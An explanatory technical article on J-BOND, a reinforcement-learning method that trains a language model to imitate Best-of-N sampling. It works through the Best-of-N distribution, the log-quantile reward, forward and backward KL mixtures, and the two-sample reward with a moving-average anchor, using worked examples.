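# J-BOND: training a language model to imitate Best-of-N sampling with the Jeffreys divergence

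## Best-of-N sampling and the reward it implies

J-BOND is a reinforcement learning algorithm for adjusting a language model to human preferences. It trains the model to produce in one attempt the kind of answer it would otherwise get by generating several and picking the best. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *BOND* as the practical form of a more general method, Best-of-N Distillation (BOND). The J stands for the Jeffreys divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are.

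Pier Giuseppe Sessa, the paper's first and corresponding author, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind with a doctorate from ETH Zürich. He also works on post-training Google's Gemma models. The paper appeared as a preprint in July 2024, and Sessa and colleagues presented a revised version at the machine learning conference ICLR in Singapore in April 2025. Both versions contain the theorem on the Best-of-N distribution, the reward that follows from it and two ways of estimating that reward.

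### RLHF and its KL penalty

J-BOND is a method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes the usual three steps of RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers until it follows requests reliably. They then collect human judgements about which answers are better and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer y a score r(y). In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model in this step is called the policy, because it defines a probability distribution π over possible answers to any prompt. The fine-tuned model it starts from is the reference policy, π_ref.

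Developers rarely maximise the score alone. The standard objective is

E[r(y)] − β_RL × KL(π || π_ref)

where the first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The KL divergence in the second term is the average, again over the policy's own answers, of log π(y) − log π_ref(y). It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy puts weight on answers that the reference policy would seldom give. The number β_RL sets the price of that drift.

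The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking and forgetting. Reward hacking is possible because the reward model only approximates what people want. A policy optimized hard enough against the reward model will find answers that score well for the wrong reasons, such as excessive length. Forgetting is the loss of abilities the model had before this round of training.

The best evidence on how well the KL divergence tracks forgetting is newer than BOND. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters on maths, science questions and tool use, then measured how much its performance had dropped on unrelated benchmarks. The divergence between the original and the trained model on the new task predicted this forgetting fairly well. A quadratic curve fitted the language-model results with R² = 0.71, and those of a toy image task with R² = 0.96. (The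 paper puts the original model first in the divergence, the reverse of the order in the RLHF penalty.) Later measurements show a less consistent relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was often negative on one dataset, though each comparison had only six data points. The penalty probably protects old abilities, but a given amount of KL does not correspond to a fixed amount of forgetting.

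### Best-of-N and what it costs

Best-of-N sampling produces higher-scoring answers without further training of the language model. It draws N answers to the prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, cite several studies in which this simple procedure improved quality more than KL-regularised reinforcement learning did at the same KL divergence.

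The drawback is that the deployed model must generate N candidates for every answer. Increasing N also brings diminishing returns. Beirami and colleagues prove that the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the reference policy at most N/(N + 1) of the time, so going from N = 2 to N = 16 takes eight times as many generations and raises that limit from 67% to 94%.

BOND moves the extra computation of Best-of-N sampling from inference to training. Sessa and colleagues aim to train a policy whose single answer has the same distribution as the best of N draws, which would give users Best-of-N quality from one generation. To train towards that distribution, they first need an expression for it.

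### The distribution of the winner

Take one prompt, and suppose that no two answers get the same score (any fixed rule for breaking ties will do). Let p(y) be the quantile of answer y: the probability that a fresh answer from the reference policy scores no higher than y. Let q(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. Only y itself ties with y, so the two differ by exactly π_ref(y). Theorem 1 of Sessa and colleagues gives the probability that Best-of-N returns y:

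π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) × p(y)^(N−1) × [1 + s + s² + … + s^(N−1)], where s = q(y)/p(y)

Best-of-N returns y if y appears among the N draws and no draw scores higher. Suppose y first appears at draw i. The i − 1 earlier draws must all score strictly lower than y, which has probability q(y)^(i−1). Draw i must be y, which has probability π_ref(y). The N − i later draws must score no higher than y, which has probability p(y)^(N−i). The cases for different i are mutually exclusive, so the probability that Best-of-N returns y is the product of these three probabilities, summed over i from 1 to N. Taking p(y)^(N−1) outside the sum leaves the bracket.

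Most of the preference for better answers comes from the factor p(y)^(N−1). With N = 16, this factor is 0.46 for an answer at the 95th percentile and about 0.00003 for one at the median. The bracket corrects for the chance of drawing the same answer more than once, and lies between 1 and N. It equals 1 for the worst answer, which can win only if all N draws produce it. For a good answer that is individually improbable, q(y) and p(y) are nearly equal, so the bracket is close to N. Most long texts from a language model are individually very improbable, so in practice the bracket is nearly constant, and the formula approaches the textbook density for the largest of N continuous random variables.

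A case with three equally likely answers and N = 2 is small enough to check by hand:

| Answer | π_ref(y) | p(y) | q(y) | Bracket, 1 + q(y)/p(y) | Best-of-2 probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1/9 |
| Middle | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/2 | 3/9 |
| Best | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 5/3 | 5/9 |

Two draws from three answers make nine equally likely pairs. Best-of-2 returns the worst answer for one of these pairs, the middle answer for three and the best answer for five. Beirami and colleagues give a shorter formula for the same distribution, p(y)^N − q(y)^N. The first term is the chance that all N draws score no higher than y, and the second is the chance that they all score strictly lower. For the three answers, the formula gives 1/9 − 0 = 1/9, 4/9 − 1/9 = 3/9 and 1 − 4/9 = 5/9. Amini, Vieira and colleagues derived the distribution at about the same time as Sessa's team, for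 a closely related training method, in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024).

### The reward behind Best-of-N

For any reward r, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective has a known form. It is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β_RL). Theorem 1 has the same shape, the reference policy multiplied by a factor that depends on how good the answer is. Sessa and colleagues match the two expressions and read off the reward that makes them equal:

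r_BOND(y) = log p(y) + 1/(N − 1) × log[1 + s + s² + … + s^(N−1)], with KL strength β = 1/(N − 1)

We can check the reward by dividing it by β, which is the same as multiplying by N − 1, and exponentiating. The first term becomes p(y)^(N−1) and the second becomes the bracket. In the three-answer case, β is 1 and the rewards are −1.10, 0 and 0.51. Their exponentials are 1/3, 1 and 5/3, and multiplying each by the reference probability of 1/3 gives 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, the same probabilities as before.

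So Best-of-N is the exact solution of an RLHF problem whose reward differs from the reward model's score. If the objective uses the raw score, Best-of-N only approximates the solution. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that Best-of-N comes close to the RLHF solution in the limit of long answers.

The second term of r_BOND never exceeds (log N)/(N − 1), which is 0.18 at N = 16, whereas log p(y) can fall without limit. Sessa and colleagues found that the second term made no significant difference in practice and left it out, keeping only log p(y), the logarithm of the quantile.

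A reward of this kind depends only on rank, so doubling every score or squeezing the scores into a narrow range doesn't change it as long as the order stays the same. Amini and colleagues note that this is useful in practice because reinforcement learning algorithms are notoriously sensitive to the scale of the reward, and Sessa and colleagues conjecture that it also makes reward hacking harder. The drawback is that if the reference policy's answers to an easy prompt are all about equally good, their quantiles still spread evenly from 0 to 1, so trivial differences push the policy strongly.

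The logarithm also makes the reward uneven across the ranking. Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the median raises log p(y) by 3.9, while moving it from the median to the top adds only 0.7, so the policy gains far more reward by giving up bad answers than by improving decent ones. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) also trains on an answer's quantile under the reference policy, but in the simplest form of the method the reward is the quantile itself, so equal increases in quantile add equal reward.

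Finally, N replaces β_RL in setting the KL strength. The implied strength is 1 at N = 2, 1/4 at N = 5 and 1/15 at N = 16, so a larger N means a weaker pull towards the reference policy. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence of the Best-of-N distribution from the reference policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.19 at N = 2 and 1.84 at N = 16. Many earlier papers had treated this bound as the exact value. In the three-answer case the divergence is 0.16, a little under the bound of 0.19. The bound is nearly exact when every individual answer is improbable and N is not too large. The choice of N therefore largely determines how far a successfully trained policy ends up from its starting point.

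### Estimating the quantile

A training algorithm cannot compute p(y) exactly, because that would require scoring every possible answer. The simplest way to estimate it is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws k answers to the same prompt from the reference policy and uses the share that score no higher than y. Sessa and colleagues tested this on XSum, a dataset for summarizing news articles in one sentence. The reference policy was a fine-tuned T5, an older Google language model, and the reward model scored whether the summary followed from the article. They drew 16 samples per prompt during training and 32 when measuring how close the trained policy was to the Best-of-N distribution.

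Sixteen samples give only a coarse estimate of the quantile, with a standard error of 0.125 at the median. For an answer at the 1st percentile, there is an 85% chance that none of the sixteen scores as low. The estimated quantile is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so an implementation needs some kind of floor. The ICLR version uses the estimated quantile itself as the reward in one section and its logarithm in another. The missing logarithm is probably a slip, since the derivation requires it. Errors also matter more as N grows, because the Best-of-N distribution raises the quantile to the power N − 1. An estimate of 0.55 instead of 0.50, well within one standard error, inflates an answer's Best-of-16 probability about fourfold.

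Amini and colleagues tested how many samples are enough to estimate a prompt's score distribution, using a small GPT-2 model that writes film reviews. For 5,000 prompts, they compared the distribution of scores in M samples with the distribution in 600. A statistical test found a difference for 4% of prompts at M = 20, 1.1% at M = 100 and none at M = 250. The test has little power when samples are few, so the 4% understates how often 20 samples are too few. At N = 10, policies trained with 32 samples per prompt were still competitive with those trained with more, although rewards and win rates generally rose with M. Matrenok and colleagues also got better results from more reference samples. Both teams draw these samples once, before training, which Sessa's team considers prohibitive when there are millions of prompts.

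Monte Carlo sampling also estimates the quantile from scratch for each prompt, even though similar prompts probably have similar score distributions. In an appendix, Sessa and colleagues try learning the quantile instead. They train a copy of the reference policy as a classifier that takes a prompt and an answer y and outputs p̂(y), an estimate of the probability that a fresh reference answer scores no higher than y. For each prompt in the batch, they draw a single reference answer y′ and compare scores. If r(y′) ≤ r(y), the loss is −log p̂(y); otherwise it is −log(1 − p̂(y)). This is binary cross-entropy, and its average is smallest when p̂(y) equals the true quantile. A single comparison gives very little information about any one prompt, but the classifier can learn from comparisons across many prompts.

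The classifier and the policy are trained at the same time. On the summarisation task with N = 8, the policy came about as close to the Best-of-N distribution as it did with Monte Carlo estimates, in both directions of the KL divergence, and reached similar log quantiles. The classifier needs only one reference answer per prompt instead of sixteen, but it requires training and running a second language model. This approach would be most useful if developers could reuse the classifier across training runs. The evidence is limited to one task and one value of N, and Sessa and colleagues call the design naive. They suggest refinements such as forcing the predicted quantiles to follow the order of the scores. J-BOND uses neither the classifier nor the Monte Carlo estimates, but a cruder reward based on two samples per prompt.

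## The Jeffreys divergence: combining forward and backward KL

To train a policy towards the Best-of-N distribution, an algorithm needs a measure of how far apart the two still are. The KL divergence gives two different answers, depending on which distribution comes first:

forward KL = KL(π_BoN || π), the average of log π_BoN(y) − log π(y) over Best-of-N answers

backward KL = KL(π || π_BoN), the average of log π(y) − log π_BoN(y) over the policy's own answers

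Many papers call the second one reverse KL. Sessa and colleagues minimise a weighted average of the two:

J_β = (1 − β) × forward KL + β × backward KL, with β between 0 and 1

Setting β to 0 leaves only the forward KL, and setting it to 1 leaves only the backward KL. The classical Jeffreys divergence, from a 1946 paper by Harold Jeffreys, is the unweighted sum of the two KLs, so β = 0.5 gives half of it. β is a mixing weight, unrelated to the KL strength 1/(N − 1) in the Best-of-N reward.

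### Mode-covering and mode-seeking

In the earlier example with three equally likely answers and N = 2, the target gives the worst, middle and best answer probabilities of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. Here is how three imperfect policies compare with it:

| Policy (worst, middle, best) | Forward KL | Backward KL | Jeffreys, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Sharpened (0.01, 0.20, 0.79) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
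| Collapsed (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The collapsed policy has a high forward KL because it almost never produces the middle answer, which the target produces a third of the time. If its probabilities for the two lower answers shrank further towards zero, the forward KL would grow without limit. The backward KL would level off at log(9/5), or about 0.59, because it averages over the policy's own answers, so answers the policy rarely produces barely affect it.

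The backward KL is large when the policy makes the opposite mistake and produces answers to which the target assigns almost no probability. At N = 16, the target assigns the worst of the three answers a probability of about 2 in 100 million. A uniform policy produces that answer a third of the time. Its backward KL is 6.9, but its forward KL is only 1.1.

So the two directions can rank the same policies differently. If a model could only be uniform or sharpened, the forward KL would favour the uniform policy and the backward KL the sharpened one. These tendencies are called mode-covering and mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the target distribution. In the textbook example of fitting a single bell curve to a target with several peaks, minimising the forward KL stretches the curve over all of them, while minimising the backward KL puts it on one. Sessa and colleagues worry that the forward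 KL leads to policies that are too spread out and the backward KL to policies that collapse onto a few answers. They propose the Jeffreys divergence to avoid both problems.

### The two gradients

In the forward KL, only the term −log π(y) depends on the policy. Its gradient is therefore

∇ forward KL = −E[∇ log π(y)], with y drawn from Best-of-N

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on Best-of-N answers, and it doesn't require any quantiles.

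The backward KL takes one more step, because the policy appears both in the logarithm and in the distribution we average over. Differentiating the logarithm contributes nothing: probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇ log π(y) over the policy's own answers is zero. What remains is

∇ backward KL = E[∇ log π(y) × (log π(y) − log π_BoN(y))], with y drawn from the policy

Theorem 1 lets us replace log π_BoN(y) with log π_ref(y) + (N − 1) × r_BOND(y), up to a constant that doesn't affect the gradient. This gives

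∇ backward KL = −(N − 1) × E[∇ log π(y) × (r_BOND(y) − (log π(y) − log π_ref(y))/(N − 1))]

Apart from the factor N − 1, this is the gradient of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, in standard RLHF with the log-quantile as the reward and a KL penalty of strength 1/(N − 1). In practice, Sessa and colleagues also reduce the gradient's noise by subtracting a baseline, the average return of the other answers in the batch.

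A full training step adds the fine-tuning gradient (forward KL) with weight 1 − β to the policy gradient (backward KL) with weight β. Suppose the collapsed policy's probabilities come from a softmax over three scores, called logits. A step down the forward gradient then raises the middle answer's logit about eight times as much as a step down the backward gradient (0.32 against 0.04). Sampling makes recovery through the backward gradient harder still, because that gradient is estimated from the policy's own answers, and only one in a hundred of those is the middle answer. The forward gradient uses Best-of-2 samples, a third of which are the middle answer.

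### Other ways of imitating Best-of-N

Several methods use only the forward KL. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) draws K answers per prompt from the current model, fine-tunes it on the highest-scoring one and repeats with the improved model. Sessa and colleagues point out that Meta also minimised the forward KL when it fine-tuned Llama 2 on Best-of-N answers. This approach is appealing because it is simple. RAFT separates sampling from training, so it can load one model at a time, while PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, typically needs four in memory. But fine-tuning on only the best answers discards the others, which carry direct information about what to avoid. The variational method of Amini's team instead uses only the backward KL.

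*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) combines supervised fine-tuning on the best of n answers with a preference loss on pairs of the best and worst answers. The preference loss depends on how much more the policy has raised the probability of the better answer than that of the worse one, relative to the reference policy. The Best-of-N formula gives the target size of this gap. When individual answers are improbable, its average on the log scale is (N − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)), or about 18 at N = 8. Like BOND, BoNBoN combines imitation of good answers with a second signal that makes bad ones less likely, but it gets that signal from ready-made pairs, whereas BOND scores what the policy currently writes.

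### Experiments with β

Sessa and colleagues first tested the mixture on the XSum summarisation task, with the same models as in their quantile experiments. They trained with β at 0, 0.5 and 1, for N = 4, 8 and 16. The policy with β = 0.5 got close to the Best-of-N distribution on both forward and backward KL, which neither objective achieved alone. Its average log quantile was about as high as with the backward KL alone, and higher than with the forward KL alone.

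In this result, the log quantiles are probably more reliable than the measured backward KL. Both depend on estimated quantiles, but errors in those estimates affect the backward KL more as N grows.

The ICLR version adds a test of J-BOND itself on Gemma 7B, with β at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The mixtures gave a better reward/KL trade-off than forward or backward KL alone, and β = 0.5 gave the best. This is more direct evidence for J-BOND's default setting, but it comes from one model and one reward model, and it measures reward rather than the quality of the answers. J-BOND also uses a much rougher reward estimate than the XSum runs. The best β may partly depend on how reliable that estimate is, so a better estimate could favour more weight on the backward KL.

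### Does the direction matter for language models?

In principle, β should not affect where training ends. Both KL divergences reach zero only when the policy equals the target, so every mixture of them has the same minimum. They also behave alike near that minimum. In the three-answer example, a policy of (0.15, 0.35, 0.50) has a forward KL of 0.0089 and a backward KL of 0.0094. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that the two gradients agree to first order when the distributions are close. β therefore matters only if the policy cannot match the target, training stops before it does, or the gradient estimates are noisy.

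The initial gap between the forward and backward KL depends heavily on N. Because the policy starts as the reference policy, the forward KL is initially the divergence that Beirami's team bounded, about 1.8 at N = 16. If individual answers are improbable, the backward KL is (N − 1) − log N, or about 12.2 at N = 16. At N = 2, the value J-BOND uses, the two are only 0.19 and 0.31. β should therefore matter less in a single round of imitating Best-of-2 than in the XSum test at N = 16, though small differences could build up over many rounds.

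Most of the evidence on language models comes from distillation, where a small student model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, argue that the distinction between mode-seeking and mode-covering doesn't carry over to this setting, because it depends on a student that can form only a single peak, and a softmax over a vocabulary has no such limit. In their toy experiments, students trained with either KL matched the teacher's distribution within 200 epochs, whatever its shape, but the forward KL fitted the likely tokens first and the backward KL fitted the unlikely ones first.

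That difference in order is a reason to combine forward and backward KL when training is short. Wu and colleagues distilled a 6.7-billion-parameter LLaMA into a 1.1-billion-parameter student and used ROUGE-L to measure how much its answers overlapped with reference answers. On their largest test set, an equal mixture scored 30.5, against 26.9 for forward KL and 27.9 for backward KL. Across two students and three test sets, the mixture beat both in four of the six comparisons and was at most 0.1 points below the better one in the other two. So even someone who rejects the mode-seeking explanation can expect β = 0.5 to work well.

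Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, reply that real students are too small and trained too briefly to reach the minimum the two directions share, so the choice of direction still matters. In their toy experiment, the two directions ended with similar results when the vocabulary had 1,000 tokens, but backward KL converged much faster when it had 50,000. Backward KL also made the output of real students less varied, with a share of distinct word pairs of 0.60, compared with 0.76 for forward KL. The students' average confidence was 0.91 with backward KL, which was higher than the teacher's, and 0.75 with forward KL.

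Zucchet and Linderman find the same pattern in entropy, which measures how spread out a model's predictions are. They prove that a student fully trained on the forward KL has higher average entropy than its teacher, by exactly the divergence that remains between them. Backward KL usually lowers entropy but can raise it when the teacher is very hard to imitate. They then distilled Qwen3 models into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on maths problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and backward KL lowered it, whether the student or the teacher generated the training text. The source of the text had an effect two to three times smaller than the choice of KL.

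Their self-distillation experiment is closer to J-BOND because its target also derives from the model being trained. The teacher was the student itself, given extra feedback about the task. With backward KL, entropy collapsed because any variety the student lost was also lost in the next teacher. Mixtures with enough forward KL avoided this. These mixtures were generalised Jensen–Shannon divergences, which also range from forward to backward KL but use a different formula. I think this is the best recent support for keeping a forward term in J-BOND, though the experiment compared next-token probabilities, not whole answers.

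Models trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks often get better at answering correctly on the first attempt but worse at finding a correct answer within many attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to the mode-seeking backward KL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute collapse mainly to the target distribution. They explain that in standard RLHF a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. With a weak KL penalty, the optimal policy is therefore itself concentrated on very few answers, so an algorithm that optimises the objective successfully will collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly traces collapse to maximising average reward, an effect that a KL penalty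 only counteracts.

For BOND, this means that N sets a limit on diversity that no choice of β can raise. In the three-answer example, the target gives the best answer 56% of the probability at N = 2 and 99.8% at N = 16. The forward KL can only stop the policy from becoming narrower than the target.

More variety is not always useful. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions as penalties for drifting from the reference policy in maths training. Backward KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than the task needed. Lambert adds that forward KL may cause more forgetting. When a model already has several modes, forward KL can take probability from them to cover a new target, whereas backward KL can shift one mode and leave the others unchanged.

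Direct comparisons also disagree about which divergence works best. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a cross-entropy of 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with backward KL, but this measure favours forward KL, which minimises a similar quantity. In *EOPSA* (2026), which distils safer behaviour into a model, forward KL beat both backward KL and the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence. In *Learning to Reason with Compressed Context* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about video and sound, the Jensen–Shannon divergence did best, with an accuracy of 44.2% on one benchmark against 42.4% for forward KL and 43.3% for backward KL. The best mixture seems to depend on the task, so the Gemma result for β = 0.5 may not transfer.

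Equal weights also don't guarantee that the two terms have equal influence. *KV-Distill* (2025), a method for compressing a model's context, found that the backward gradient was larger almost everywhere and gave the forward term more than half the weight to compensate. Luong and colleagues explain that this can happen because the forward gradient on a logit always lies between −1 and 1, while the backward gradient can grow without limit when the student favours a token with near-zero probability under the teacher. In the three-answer example at N = 16, a uniform policy's backward gradient on the worst answer's logit is 3.2, and its forward gradient is 0.33. For the collapsed policy at N = 2, however, the forward gradient dominated. A fixed β can therefore balance the two terms differently at different points in training.

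Otherwise, β can matter only through noise. *Jeffreys Flow* (2026) uses the same weighted divergence to sample from physical systems. The forward KL is the weak point there because, although it prevents collapse, it can only be as accurate as the samples it learns from. In BOND, the weak point is the backward KL. Best-of-N sampling gives exact samples from the target, so the forward KL's fine-tuning gradient is correct on average even at N = 2. The backward KL's policy gradient relies on an estimated quantile, and the logarithm of a noisy estimate is wrong even on average. The forward term therefore gives training a signal free of that error, which is more valuable when fewer samples are used to estimate the quantile.

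## The two-sample reward, the moving anchor and the training step

A small N limits the effect of errors in the estimated quantile and reduces the compute needed for the forward term. But Best-of-2 alone is a modest target, because its answers beat a fresh answer from the reference policy at most two times in three. J-BOND therefore applies Best-of-2 repeatedly, training the policy to imitate the Best-of-2 answers of a model that improves during training. This model, called the anchor, starts as a copy of the reference policy and follows the policy as it trains.

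### Repeating Best-of-2

If a policy imitates Best-of-2 perfectly, each of its answers is equivalent to the better of two answers from the reference policy, so the better of two of its answers is equivalent to the best of four. A second round of imitation therefore gives Best-of-4, a third gives Best-of-8, and M rounds give Best-of-2^M. Ten rounds are equivalent to Best-of-1,024, although no round compares more than two answers. In terms of quantiles, a Best-of-2 answer scores no higher than y with probability p(y)², and the next round squares this to p(y)⁴. Sessa and colleagues call this procedure iterative BOND, and it also works with other small values of n in place of 2.

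The formula log N − (N − 1)/N gives the KL divergence from the reference policy after each perfect round, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms):

| Rounds of Best-of-2 | Equivalent N | KL from the reference policy | Added by the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.84 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.69 |

After the first few rounds, each doubling of N adds about log 2, or 0.69 nats. If rounds take about equally long, the KL should therefore rise in a nearly straight line, and J-BOND's training curves on Gemma show this. The explanation is rough, because real rounds are imperfect and the formula is an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the likeliest answer is far below 1. At N = 1,024, every answer would have to be much rarer than one in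 a million, which is usually true of long answers but may not be true of short ones. With two equally likely answers, the KL cannot exceed 0.69 nats, however large N gets.

Sessa and colleagues tested iteration on the XSum summarisation task with β = 0.5. They copied the policy into the anchor every 1,000 steps, with n = 2 or n = 4, and compared this with ordinary BOND at N = 4, 8 and 16. With a fixed N, the reward and the log quantile levelled off, sooner for smaller N. The iterative runs kept improving without a large N, and n = 4 improved faster than n = 2. At the same KL from the reference policy, however, iterative and fixed-N runs reached about the same log quantile.

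The moving anchor also removes the limit that a fixed N places on training. If nothing else held the policy back, repeated perfect rounds would eventually leave only the answer that the reward model scores highest. *BOND* warns that too large an N leads to over-optimization of the reward, and ten rounds of Best-of-2 carry the same risk as one round of Best-of-1,024. Developers therefore have to decide when to stop training instead of choosing N in advance. According to *Faster WIND* (2024), repeated Best-of-N distillation, including with a slow-moving anchor, converges to the Nash equilibrium of a regularised two-player game. Each player is a policy trying to beat the other's answers, and at equilibrium neither can gain by changing alone.

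Sessa and colleagues compare BOND to iterated amplification, Paul Christiano and colleagues' proposal for training AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. In that proposal, a person works with several copies of a model to solve harder problems than either could alone, a new model learns to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats. BOND's amplification step is to generate several answers and compare their rewards. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) draw a similar comparison in *WARP*, a method for averaging the weights of several trained models, and add that such iteration would require repeated safety assessments. BOND shares iterated amplification's loop of amplifying and imitating, but its reward model stays fixed while the policy improves, so more rounds can't correct the reward model's mistakes.

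### A reward from two comparisons

For each prompt, J-BOND draws one answer from the policy and two from the anchor. The XSum runs used 16 samples to estimate each quantile, but generating text is the main bottleneck in this kind of training, so J-BOND uses fewer. Both terms of the Jeffreys divergence use the two anchor answers. The better one is an exact Best-of-2 sample for the forward term, and the policy's answer is compared with both for the backward term.

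The backward term needs log p(y), where p(y) is now the quantile of the policy's answer among the anchor's answers. With two samples, the estimate of p(y) can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. An exactly average answer would get that reward a quarter of the time, and even an answer at the 90th percentile would get it once in a hundred tries. Sessa and colleagues replace the estimate with a simpler rule:

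r_J-BOND(y) = −log 16 if y scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise

The constant, about −2.77, comes from matching the two rewards at the median. Each anchor answer scores higher than y with probability 1 − p(y), so both do with probability (1 − p(y))². If the penalty is α, the expected reward is α × (1 − p(y))². Setting this equal to log p(y) at p(y) = 0.5 gives α/4 = log 0.5, so α = 4 × log 0.5 = −log 16. The match is also close at some other quantiles:

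| Quantile p(y) | Expected J-BOND reward | log p(y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.72 | −4.61 |
| 0.1 | −2.25 | −2.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | −0.03 | −0.11 |

The two rewards differ most for very bad answers. The logarithm keeps falling as p(y) approaches zero, while the J-BOND reward never drops below −2.77, so a terrible answer is penalized only slightly more than one at the 10th percentile. Moving from the 90th percentile to the best answer raises the J-BOND reward by only 0.03, compared with 0.11 for the logarithm. Sessa and colleagues also tried rewarding y for beating one anchor answer and losing to the other, but saw no gains. No reward that depends only on how many of two anchor answers y beats can match the logarithm everywhere, because its expected value is a quadratic function of p(y), which stays finite at zero.

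A single reward is still very noisy, with a mean of −0.69 and a standard deviation of 1.2 for a median answer. But the noise averages out over many prompts because the expected reward is finite. At the start of a round, when the policy equals the anchor, its answer is the worst of the three a third of the time. If the policy matched Best-of-2 exactly, this would happen only a sixth of the time.

The new reward slightly changes what the backward term aims for. For N = 2 the KL strength is 1, so the best policy for the backward term is proportional to the anchor multiplied by the exponential of the expected reward:

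π(y) ∝ π_anchor(y) × 16^(−(1 − p(y))²)

When individual answers are improbable, scores are effectively continuous, and this target can be compared directly with Best-of-2. It gives answers at p = 0, 0.5 and 1 about 0.12, 0.96 and 1.91 times their density under the anchor, while Best-of-2 gives them 0, 1 and 2 times. The two targets are also close by other measures. An answer drawn from this target beats a fresh anchor answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for Best-of-2, and its KL from the anchor is 0.21, compared with 0.19.

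The important difference between the new target and Best-of-2 is again among the worst answers. The bottom 1% of the anchor's answers would make up 0.12% of the new target's output, twelve times their share under Best-of-2. This weakens the strong push away from bad answers that is one of the log-quantile reward's main advantages. The forward term partly compensates because it still trains on true Best-of-2 answers.

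### One update, step by step

The following example uses β = 0.5, η = 0.02 and γ = 1, with made-up scores and probabilities for a single prompt. η is how fast the anchor moves, and γ is the strength of an extra pull towards it.

1. The policy writes an answer y, which the reward model scores at 1.2. The anchor writes two answers, with scores of 1.5 and 2.3.
2. For the forward term, J-BOND keeps the anchor answer with the score of 2.3. The gradient is minus the gradient of this answer's log-probability under the policy, with weight 1 − β = 0.5.
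3. For the backward term, y scored below both anchor answers, so its reward is −2.77. Suppose its log-probability is −40.0 under the policy and −40.5 under the anchor. Subtracting the difference of 0.5, which is the KL penalty built into the backward term, gives a return of −3.27. J-BOND can then subtract a baseline. If that is −1.00, the result is −2.27. The gradient is therefore 2.27 × ∇ log π(y), and multiplying by β gives 1.14 × ∇ log π(y).
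4. The extra KL term uses the same difference in log-probability. It contributes γ × 0.5 × ∇ log π(y), or 0.50 × ∇ log π(y).
5. The total is 1.64 × ∇ log π(y) minus 0.5 times the gradient for the anchor's better answer. After averaging over the batch, the optimiser steps in the opposite direction, which makes y less likely and the better anchor answer more likely.
6. Every weight of the anchor moves 2% of the way towards the updated policy. If a weight is 0.500 in the anchor and 0.510 in the policy, the anchor's new value is 0.5002.

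The Gemma experiments used batches of 128 prompts, the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. At three answers per prompt, each batch requires 384 generations. With 16 anchor samples per prompt, it would require 2,176.

The extra KL term makes the target improvement in each round smaller. In the backward term, the KL penalty would otherwise have the same weight as the reward, but the extra term makes it 1 + γ/β times as strong, or three times as strong in the example. Since the KL strength is 1/(N − 1), this corresponds roughly to imitating Best-of-1.33 instead of Best-of-2. (The formula for the Best-of-N distribution also works for fractional N.) The forward term's target is still Best-of-2.

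### Why the anchor is a moving average

The XSum runs replaced the anchor all at once every 1,000 steps. J-BOND instead updates it a little after every step:

θ_anchor ← (1 − η) × θ_anchor + η × θ_policy

where θ stands for the weights of each model. This is an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, in which older versions count for less and less. At η = 0.02, about half of the anchor comes from the last 34 steps.

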